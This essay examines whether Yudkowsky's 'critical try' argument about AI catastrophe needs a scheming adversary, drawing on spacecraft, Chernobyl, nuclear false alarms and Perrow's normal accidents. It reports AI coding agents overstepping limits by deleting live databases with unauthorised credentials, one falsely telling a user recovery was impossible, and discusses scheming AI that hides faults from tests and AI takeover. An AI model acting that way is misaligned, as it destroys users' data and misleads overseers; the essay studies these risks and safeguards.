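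## Whether the "first critical try" argument needs an adversary

People can rerun a task, replay a failed run or test a fix only if they survive the failure and still have something to work on. A critical try is an attempt whose failure would be too severe to allow another. Yudkowsky argues that humanity will face at least one critical try with advanced AI and is not on course to pass it. He usually imagines the AI turning against people. But people can also lose their only chance when nobody is working against them, so parts of the argument may apply to AI systems without persistent goals.

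### How the argument works

Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds.) His subject is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue goals that people can live with. In outline, he argues:

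1. At some point people will run an AI system that is capable enough to kill everyone if its alignment fails.
2. Until then, they can experiment on weaker systems and learn from their mistakes.
3. The dangerous system and its circumstances will differ from everything in those experiments, so methods that used to work may stop working.
4. If they do, everyone dies, and nobody can learn from the mistake.

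He doesn't think alignment is impossible, and he expects that people with unlimited retries would find out which ideas work within a hundred years. He would settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks people have little time, because he expects five other developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first.

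Most of the dangerous systems in Yudkowsky's examples act without permission. They hire people over the internet, build smarter successors on hacked computers or manipulate their operators. But in his first example, people have authorised the system to build molecular machines. Suppose they ask for a tiny machine that eats spilled oil and copies itself, and the system makes a mistake in the part that stops the copying. It could do enormous damage without having any goals. Yudkowsky also compares powerful AI to a nuclear core, which has no goals but will melt down unless its design actively prevents it.

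In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He uses "oneshotness" to mean having only one chance to solve a problem, and "Murphy's curses" to mean the features that make such problems hard. These include inaccessibility, novelty, ruin and rapidity, which he illustrates with two spacecraft and a war.

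### Two lost spacecraft and a fallen country

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Nobody could replace it, but the engineers had designed the lander to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to fix the mistake. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but never regained contact.

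This is the problem of inaccessibility. Engineers on Earth could correct many kinds of fault over the radio link, but not a fault in the link itself. They knew something had gone wrong but could not repair it. The lander did not resist correction and would have executed any instruction that reached it.

Mars Observer shows how novel conditions can cause a failure. NASA launched it in 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, understood the physics well and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

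NASA survived both failures and later sent other spacecraft to Mars. Yudkowsky's example of ruin, a failure that leaves you unable to try again, is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. The forts left a gap at the Ardennes, a forest that French commanders expected to delay a German army for at least three days and probably a week, long enough to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army got through faster than the French had planned for, and France fell within weeks.

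The invasion also shows that a threat can develop step by step and still move too quickly for people to respond. Divisions crossed the border one after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between the arrival of the first and the second.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* corrects the history, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux. The forts were meant to channel an invasion through the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it in one great battle. They largely did, but the army lost the battle. The correction changes which part of the plan failed, but France still didn't get to fight the battle again.

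Unlike the two space missions, the war involved an adversary, since German planners were looking for a weak point in the French defences. An adversary can turn a small weakness into a near-certain failure. Suppose a sea wall protects 90 percent of a coast. A storm that strikes at random will hit the unprotected part 10 percent of the time, but an invading fleet with a good map will head straight for it.

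Another commenter points out that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked. In a war between equally matched sides, each side has about a 50 percent chance of winning, even though neither can start again. So you can infer little about how likely you are to fail from the fact that you have only one try.

### What makes a try critical

Carlsmith made a similar point in 2024, observing that any action based on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if being wrong would be disastrous. When you drink a bottle of water, you assume that it isn't poisoned, and if you are wrong, you could die before you can learn from the mistake. You drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. A small scientific experiment near a supervolcano might conceivably trigger an eruption that kills everyone, but if the evidence makes this improbable enough, the permanence of extinction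 is not a reason to cancel the experiment.

People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real thing. Carlsmith suspects that the main worry about AI is that this kind of practice won't be possible, but he treats that as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

To find the point at which alignment first becomes critical, he uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. This is the ability of one or more AI systems to disempower humanity if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds:

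- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- **Coordination:** a group of agents could take over by working together, and they have the means to do so.
- **Short-term correlation:** a group of agents would disempower humanity if they all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen if they all sought power over a longer period.

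Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one system. A coordination advantage is harder to prevent, because people may need AI systems to guard against other AI systems, and the guards could join the attack. Cutting off communication between the systems might help, but it would not prevent a short-term correlation advantage, because systems can act at the same time without communicating. For example, a war might give many of them the same opportunity. People have a better chance when the failures are further apart. If one system escapes in March and another in September, people have six months to regain control of the first before the second escapes.

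All four definitions concern what AI systems could do if they tried, or if they sought power. This suits Carlsmith's purpose of identifying when human survival starts to depend on the systems' goals. A system without persistent goals could have a decisive strategic advantage but no reason to use it beyond its current task.

But a try can be critical even if no AI system has such an advantage. The system that designs the oil-eating machine might not be able to overpower anyone. Carlsmith also notes that people may rely on claims about what a system cannot do. If engineers put an AI system in charge of a reactor because they believe it cannot turn off the cooling, that decision is a critical try with respect to their belief, regardless of the system's goals.

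Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on whether a failure can be final, whether such a failure is likely, and whether safe tests predict what will happen in dangerous conditions. An adversary matters to all three, but not equally.

### Whether failure can be final

One commenter on *Irretrievability* objects that extinction is always irreversible. If "one-shot" means only that, every extinction risk is one-shot and the label adds nothing.

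Another commenter replies that a try is critical when it is likely to prevent further tries. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth. If there is time to send a rocket to deflect it, see what happens and send another, the first rocket is not a critical try, even though there is a deadline. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could find out whether it worked until the asteroid arrived.

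This definition is helpful because it requires an explanation of how a failure would use up the remaining chances. If the failed attempt is a hostile superintelligence, the explanation is easy because the superintelligence would stop people from building a better one. If the system has no persistent goals, the failure has to prevent further attempts in some other way. It might kill the people who would have made the next attempt, spread by itself, as the oil-eating machines would, or destroy the means of repair, as the Viking update did.

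A failure can be final without an adversary, and AI agents already make mistakes that their users cannot undo. But nearly all irreversible mistakes are final only for a particular file, machine or person. To threaten humanity as a whole, a mistake must also do enormous damage. An adversary could deliberately increase the damage. Without one, people must already have given the system enough power to do that much damage, or the damage must spread through some other process.

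### Whether failure is likely

When failures are survivable, people benefit from more tries. When one failure is enough to end everything, the effect of repetition is reversed. If each try has a 1 percent chance of ruin and the tries are independent, the chance of surviving 100 of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 percent. If the chance of ruin is 0.1 percent per try, people survive 100 tries about 90 percent of the time, but by 1,000 tries their chance is back to about 37 percent.

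The assumption of independence matters a lot. Suppose the 1 percent represents doubt about a single fact, such as whether a type of system is safe. If it is safe, all 100 tries will succeed, and if it isn't, the first will end in ruin. The chance of surviving all 100 is then 99 percent. Carlsmith similarly points out that a decision may frighten people only because they don't know whether it is safe, and turn out to be safe however they carry it out.

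People may also learn as they go. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a twentieth after each success, their chance of surviving never drops below about 82 percent, no matter how many tries they make. Yudkowsky's critics care so much about learning because it can make the total risk level off instead of continuing to add up.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses higher figures in another comment on *Irretrievability*. He thinks a single critical try with ordinary human overconfidence might succeed about two thirds of the time, so two independent tries would both succeed only 44 percent of the time. He expects several critical tries because he thinks each generation of AI will help build the next, and that an aligned generation could still build a misaligned one. After allowing for commercial competition, secrecy and poor understanding of how AI works, he puts the chance of failure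 at 80 or 90 percent if companies continue with their current plans.

Several of his reasons do not require an adversary. Companies can rush, withhold evidence from one another and engage in wishful thinking with any kind of AI system. But his main example of a critical failure is a system that schemes, pretending to share its developers' goals so that it can gain power later. The MIRI essay likewise relies on instrumental convergence to explain why an AI system that doesn't care about people would want to disempower them.

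A short comment about scheming shows most clearly why this assumption matters. The commenter argues that people get only one chance if an alignment failure produces a system that schemes for power, but that other failures, such as a system that finds a way to score well without doing its job, aren't existential. On this view, the main question is how likely scheming is when alignment fails.

This is the second-chances argument in miniature, and a formula shows what it leaves out. Let f be the chance that alignment fails and s the chance that a failure produces a schemer. Let a be the chance that a schemer causes ruin, and b the chance that a failed system that isn't a schemer causes ruin. Then

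P(ruin) = f × [s × a + (1 − s) × b].

The comment sets b to zero without giving a reason. Suppose instead that b is 2 percent, f is 50 percent, s is 20 percent and a is 50 percent, all invented figures. The chance of ruin is 5.8 percent, and failures without scheming contribute 0.8 percentage points of it. If s is 1 percent, the chance of ruin falls to about 1.2 percent, but failures without scheming account for four fifths of it. If each of 50 systems independently carried this smaller risk, people would have about a 54 percent chance of surviving them all.

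So people who think scheming is unlikely have good reason to be less worried overall, but the smaller the chance of scheming, the more their remaining risk depends on b, which is hard to estimate. Difficult engineering projects often fail without any adversary. A commenter who used to work as an aerospace engineer says until about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats (small satellites that universities often build from ready-made parts) never made contact after launch or went silent within days.

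This doesn't mean b is anywhere near half, because a failed satellite usually just stops working. Most faults in AI systems similarly make them less useful rather than more destructive. A schemer is dangerous because its abilities remain intact and it uses them against people. An accident is destructive only through bad luck, or because the system was doing something so dangerous that even a modest error could be disastrous. Without an adversary, each failure is therefore probably much less likely to be ruinous, though this doesn't determine how many failures people will have to survive.

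### Whether safe tests predict dangerous conditions

Yudkowsky's case for a high chance of failure depends heavily on the claim that safe experiments will not teach people enough. In the MIRI essay, he argues that developers have to train a system where it can do no serious harm and hope that the good behaviour carries over, because they cannot let it kill its operators and then correct it. But a more intelligent system will have new options, and problems may appear for the first time or return after an earlier fix.

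His clearest example is deception. A system may learn to mislead its developers by looking aligned, but only once it is intelligent enough. He suggests that, without better information, people might guess that deception appears about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems, in which case about half of the problems would first appear when systems can already hide them.

In *Irretrievability*, he compares the problem to lending money. You can't find out whether to trust somebody with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because even a thief may return the ten dollars and wait for a better opportunity. Kokotajlo adds that this makes AI harder to test than rockets or cars, which don't try to work out whether they are being tested. It is as if a spacecraft's software had a setting that indicated whether astronauts were on board, and nobody could find out what else the setting affected.

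This problem is much less serious without an adversary, because the system is not waiting for a better opportunity. But it may still respond differently to tests because they look different from ordinary work.

The best-known objection to the argument comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accused Yudkowsky of moving between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

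A defender of Yudkowsky replies in the comments on *Irretrievability* that Yudkowsky was asking whether people can learn enough, not whether they can learn anything. If a painter asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, it doesn't help to tell her that selling paintings brings in money. Yudkowsky says in the post that he never claimed people should ignore experiments and work everything out from theory.

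That is a fair clarification, but it doesn't settle the main question, which is how much work with weaker AI systems will reduce the risk. The AI researcher Sam Marks agrees that there will be critical tries, and expects this work to reduce the risk substantially. He says the post does not change his mind because the disagreement is about how much the work will help. The spacecraft and fort examples show that preparation can fall short, but they are not evidence of how far short it will fall for AI.

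Systems without persistent goals do not deliberately hide their faults until release, which supports Christiano's side. A fault in a weaker system is therefore more likely to show up while people can still study it. But novelty can make tests misleading even without an adversary.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI system manages a city's water supply and engineers test it for 3,000 simulated days without a failure. If the tests represented real conditions, this would be good evidence that the system fails on fewer than one day in a thousand. But the engineers never simulated a drought and a power cut on the same day. The two coincide on one day in a thousand, and the system fails on half of those days. Over ten years, the city has about an 84 percent chance of at least one failure. The system behaved the same way throughout, and the engineers were wrong only about which conditions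 it would meet.

Approaching danger gradually doesn't always help either. One commenter imagines people who fear that a large nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They can't settle the matter by testing a bomb a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size, and so on. If there is a threshold, every smaller explosion may be harmless, and the first test to reveal the danger may be the one that ignites the atmosphere. To rule out the danger, they need to understand the physics well enough to predict the larger explosion from the smaller ones. Likewise, a record of harmless smaller AI systems is reassuring only if somebody can explain why a larger one should behave similarly.

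Kokotajlo treats a "first" try as a matter of degree. If ten identical capsules have carried astronauts safely to the space station, sending an eleventh with different astronauts is hardly a first try. A new AI system may differ from its predecessor in design, training and working conditions at once, and developers may test these changes separately before combining them. Similarly, a car that works for a day in a workshop may break down after years of dust and snow.

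He suggests two ways to make a first critical try less dangerous. Testing the system in realistic conditions makes the attempt less of a first try, and adding monitoring and backups makes it less critical by helping people survive a failure. Both should work better when the system is not trying to defeat them. A schemer may recognise a realistic test and look for gaps in the monitoring, whereas an ordinary fault will show up whenever the right conditions occur and somebody is watching for it.

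But recreating dangerous conditions can be dangerous in itself. Reactors of the type used at Chernobyl had run for years before one exploded during a safety test in 1986. According to a commenter on *Irretrievability*, at least two people had already described in classified reports how such a reactor could explode. The authorities thought a technical fix was too expensive, so they told operators to avoid the conditions that could cause an explosion. But the control room did not display a value the operators needed to know when they were getting close to those conditions. A computer in another building had to calculate it.

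## Single errors that cannot be undone

The explosion at Chernobyl took seconds, and forty years later Ukraine still bars people from living near the reactor. Nobody could undo the explosion, but the Soviet authorities could evacuate the nearby towns, rehouse the residents and build a shelter over the ruins. It therefore helps to ask how much of a mistake people can reverse, and what that would require.

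### Degrees of irreversibility

Errors fall roughly into four groups:

- **Undone at once:** somebody deletes a file and takes it back out of the recycle bin.
- **Undone at a cost:** a bridge collapses, and the town spends two years and a lot of money rebuilding it.
- **Compensated for but not undone:** a surgeon removes the wrong kidney, and the hospital pays the patient, who still lacks a kidney.
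- **Permanent:** no payment comes close to making up for the loss, or nobody is left to receive it. Human extinction is the extreme case.

An error is irreversible if society cannot undo the damage with the resources and time it has. Time matters because a backup that takes a month to restore is little help to a hospital that needs a patient's records tonight.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why irreversibility should affect a decision before anything has gone wrong. If people expect to learn more later, keeping a choice open has value in itself, which economists call option value.

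Suppose a hospital has a room full of old paper records. If it shreds them, it can rent out the room for £10,000 a year. In a year's time it will find out whether researchers want the records for a study. There is a 20 percent chance that they will, which would make the records worth £75,000 in the second year. Otherwise they are worth nothing. (All the figures are invented.) Over two years, the hospital can expect:

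Shred now: 10,000 + 10,000 = £20,000

Keep for both years regardless: 0.2 × 75,000 = £15,000

Keep for a year, then decide: 0.2 × 75,000 + 0.8 × 10,000 = £23,000

A manager who compares only the first two plans will shred the records. Waiting is better, because shredding is permanent and she can still do it next year. Keeping the records is worth £8,000 more if she can change her mind later than if she can't, and that difference is the option value. It would be zero if she were going to learn nothing during the year.

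An irreversible choice can still be the better one after accounting for option value. If the rent were £15,000 a year, shredding now would bring in £30,000 and waiting only £27,000. But somebody has to notice that the choice is irreversible before they can take that into account.

### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. It was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the accident to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this account:

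1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for tests, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions.
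4. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and didn't check.
5. It sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later, PocketOS had lost its live database and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and email confirmations.

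Crane wrote his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data, and some of the journalists who retold it didn't know either. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the missing months as a permanent loss, which turned out to be wrong. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway say the data was restored, within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive contacting Crane that Sunday.

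In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He says PocketOS has all its data back. No outsider seems to have checked this, but Crane had been talking to lawyers the day before and had little reason to help Railway exaggerate.

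The PocketOS failure was therefore one that people could undo, though it caused about two days of disruption and a lot of emergency work, some of which the recovery made unnecessary. The case is still good evidence that a capable agent can do great damage by guessing, with no sign of a lasting goal, but it does little to show that such damage is permanent.

The recovery also depended on somebody knowing that it was possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether any backup existed. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Nobody in the discussion mentioned disaster backups, and the forum's software later marked the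 problem as solved because nobody had posted for a while. That volume may have had no backup, but people can also lose recoverable data by believing too early that it is gone.

### Other reported losses

An AI agent can lead people to believe that an error cannot be undone when it can. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. The details come from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

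Lemkin did not know whether the agent had made up its answer or was unaware of the restore function. Either way, the answer was false, with no apparent motive, and could have made the loss permanent if he had believed it. An agent's account of an accident can be wrong even when the agent admits fault, so the explanation that the PocketOS agent wrote afterwards, listing the rules it had broken, also calls for caution.

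In July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's newer model Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database of a developer's personal project, according to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page. It ran a tool that needs a disposable database, but gave it the address of the live one, and the tool wiped all 22 tables. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) adds that within minutes the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The story comes from one anonymous Reddit post. If it is accurate, the developer did not get everything back even though the agent cooperated fully.

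The AI Incident Database records a similar accident two weeks earlier. An engineer said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had emptied a table in his live database while cleaning up after a test. His project's settings listed the live database's address as the test address, so the agent was acting on a human mistake. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

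The largest loss of work is the one in which AI's role is least certain. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* explains that the claim comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Nobody disputes that the edit is gone and that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to some time in 2027.

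These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents delete things, because people rarely write posts about agents that deleted nothing. No one in these cases lost everything, and the outcome depended much more on the backups than on the agent.

### How reversible design limits a loss

Engineers can use the same observation before an accident. When customers deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway already kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but the command that the PocketOS agent used skipped this delay. Railway has since applied the delay to that command too. The delay has option value because it gives the company two days to learn that a deletion was a mistake, and it costs only two days of storage.

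Abdelwahab summarizes the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway also lets customers review a set of changes before any of them takes effect. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person, and backups that the original deletion cannot reach. Both men want access keys to allow only what a task requires. Crane says Railway did not offer such keys, while Abdelwahab says it did, but that the process for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious.

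Separate backups are especially useful because they limit the loss without anyone having to predict what the AI system will do. If a company copies its data to another site every six hours and can restore it in two, a deletion sets it back at most about eight hours, whatever the cause. A careless system also has no reason to seek out the backups, unlike a system with a lasting aim that they threaten.

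But each safeguard covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of. A few weeks after Railway described its disaster backups, another customer, docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same help after a command inside the database had destroyed its contents. The reply was that Railway could not reverse it. The volume was intact, and from Railway's side the command looked like ordinary use. (The customer had saved a copy of the damaged files and was trying to rebuild the data from those.)

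People also remove safeguards that slow them down. Confirmation prompts provide protection only if someone reads them, but one reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says that many developers set their agents to confirm everything automatically.

The more serious objection is that some actions cannot be undone at all. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, retrieve a virus that has spread through a population, or make people forget how to build a weapon. The Viking 1 update could not be undone because it cut the radio link that engineers would have used to reverse it. Backups are useless for such actions, so every safeguard has to work before the action takes place.

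### False alarms of nuclear attack

The best record of how such safeguards work comes from nuclear weapons, because warning systems have several times given false alarms of an attack. None of these systems was an AI or had goals.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data simulating an attack for a test had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that they had detected no missiles. The error did not lead to war because the officers had a few minutes to check the warning against sources that did not pass through the faulty computer.

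On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, this time because a computer chip that cost less than a dollar was faulty. Bomber crews started their engines. But people could tell the alarm was false, because the number of missiles on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense and the sensors again detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. He reported the warning as a false alarm before anyone could be sure. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have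 had to decide how to respond, and within a few minutes ground radar would have found no missiles. Historians disagree about how close the incident came to causing a war.

This record of three successes out of three is too short to prove that the safeguards were good. If each alarm had carried a 20 percent chance of war, people would still have got through all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). It is also not certain that a nuclear war would have done permanent damage to humanity as a whole. It could have killed hundreds of millions of people directly, and researchers disagree about how many more would have starved and whether civilisation would have recovered.

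In all three cases, the warning system could only raise an alarm. People still had to decide whether to fire, and they might doubt a false alarm.

### The release of a self-spreading organism

Once released, a living organism can spread without anyone making a further decision. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a rabbit virus in quarantine on Wardang Island, off South Australia, to see whether to use it against wild rabbits. The virus got past both the quarantine and the sea, probably on flying insects, and killed millions of rabbits within months of reaching the mainland. The escape was not a catastrophe for people because the virus does not infect humans.

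A human virus may have escaped in a similar way. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had vanished twenty years earlier reappeared and spread around the world. It had changed so little that many scientists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Its descendants circulated until 2009. The strain was fairly mild, and most people over about 25 had some immunity from its earlier circulation, but nobody had planned either of these protections.

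In 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about a hypothetical organism that might lack such limits. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. The scientists thought that nobody would be able to build such bacteria for at least a decade, and they recommended that nobody try. For now, a laboratory error cannot cause this catastrophe because nobody can make the bacteria.

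### Whether an unaimed error could end civilisation

One reply is that a mistake could end civilisation only through extraordinary bad luck, because there are countless ways to do a job badly and very few would kill everyone. Unless an adversary was searching for one of those few, it would happen only by chance. History offers some support for this, since new diseases have emerged by accident throughout the human past and none has killed everyone.

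In practice, errors cluster around the work a system is already doing, whereas the reply assumes they are scattered at random over everything that could happen. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and guessed that deleting a volume would do so. Similarly, a missile warning system has only a few ways to fail, and one of them is to report an attack that isn't happening.

Suppose an AI system makes one random error a day, and each error is equally likely to be any of a million actions, one of which is disastrous. On average, it will take the disastrous action after about 2,700 years. A second system makes errors at the same rate, but its job involves only a hundred possible actions, one of them equally disastrous. On average, it will take its disastrous action after about a hundred days, without pursuing any goal.

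Safeguards can make up the difference. If three independent checks each miss one disastrous action in a hundred, the second system will cause a disaster about once in 270,000 years on average. But if all three rely on the same faulty screen and fail together, they protect no better than one check, and the average falls to about once in 27 years. PocketOS had the same weakness on a small scale when its database and ordinary backups were in one volume.

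So the reply is sound for most AI systems, which have no access to anything that could end civilisation. It is much weaker for a system that is connected to nuclear weapons or that designs organisms that can spread by themselves. There are few such positions, and people can identify them in advance and decide what to put there. In November 2024, for example, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers the decision to launch, but the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all began earlier, in the equipment used to detect an attack.

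## Speed, tight coupling and complexity as limits on correction

The officers who exposed the false missile alarms had a few minutes to contact the radar stations. Operators of other systems may have less time, or may not understand what has gone wrong until it is too late. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with both problems will occasionally have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. His theory does not depend on motives, so it applies to AI systems without persistent goals just as it applies to pumps and valves.

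### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

A system's parts, design, procedures and operators can all fail. Backups and alarms usually deal with one failure at a time. Perrow studied what happens when two or more small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw.

A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot readily see. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can travel backwards through the process. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Complexity also grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so engineers can test every part and still have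 tested very few of the combinations.

In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that there is little room to intervene. A university is loosely coupled, because someone else can teach an absent lecturer's class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision.

Perrow put the two properties together in a chart, which looks roughly like this:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
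|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand how it fails. A university often faces unexpected problems but usually has time to deal with them. Operators of a nuclear plant may have to act before they understand the problem, and the wrong action can make it worse. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the systems work, even if they are very rare. He thought society should abandon the most dangerous of these systems, scale them back, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

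Perrow was also suspicious of the usual remedy of adding more safety devices. Each device is another part that can fail, mislead the operators or interact with something else. *Normal Accidents* uses the example of Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped to cause the explosion.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory by studying an accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the equipment that carried heat away from one of the reactors. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but the radioactive material in its core kept producing heat.

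In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow counted four failures. The pumps stopped. Valves on the backup water supply were wrongly shut. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open, so cooling water escaped. An indicator light then led the operators to think that the relief valve had closed. Perrow explains that the plant had added this light after the valve failed once before, but to save money had chosen one that showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone.

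Instead, the operators made the accident worse by following their training. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that they had no gauge for the water level around the core, so they judged it by the level in a connected tank. That level was high, and they cut back the emergency water that the core needed because they were afraid of overfilling the tank. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and more than half of the core melted.

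A presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow disagreed, and *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him as saying, "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

The accident was less surprising than the theory suggests. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo warning about this mistake, but it never reached Three Mile Island. Perrow replies that plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety problems a year, and that the important one stood out only in hindsight. He also notes that the new instructions the company sent out after the accident proved dangerous when another plant followed them a few months later.

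Even so, people eventually completed most of the correction cycle. The building around the reactor contained nearly all of the radioactive material. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average of about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The owners lost the reactor, but workers had removed the damaged fuel by 1990, and the NRC changed its rules on training, instruments and emergency planning.

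Perrow himself later argued that catastrophes are hard to produce. In 1984 a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people. The US government then counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each lacked some condition for a catastrophe, such as many people living downwind. This supports the second-chances argument, although the record is partly due to luck.

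### Damage before a stop

When damage builds up at a steady rate, a simple formula shows why speed matters:

Damage = rate of damage × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an AI agent makes 100 faulty transactions a second. Staff take three minutes to notice, 90 seconds to decide what to do and 30 seconds to cut off the agent's access. In those five minutes, the agent makes 30,000 faulty transactions, whereas a clerk who made the same mistake once a minute would make five. If the staff noticed or decided a minute sooner, they would prevent 6,000 of the agent's faulty transactions.

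The calculation changes when damage feeds on itself. If it doubles at regular intervals, then

Damage = initial damage × 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time).

Suppose a faulty program copies itself between computers, and the number of affected computers doubles every 30 seconds. If it starts on one computer, it will have reached 1,024 after five minutes and more than a million after ten. Staff who respond 30 seconds sooner would halve the damage, whereas with the faulty transactions they would have reduced it by only a tenth.

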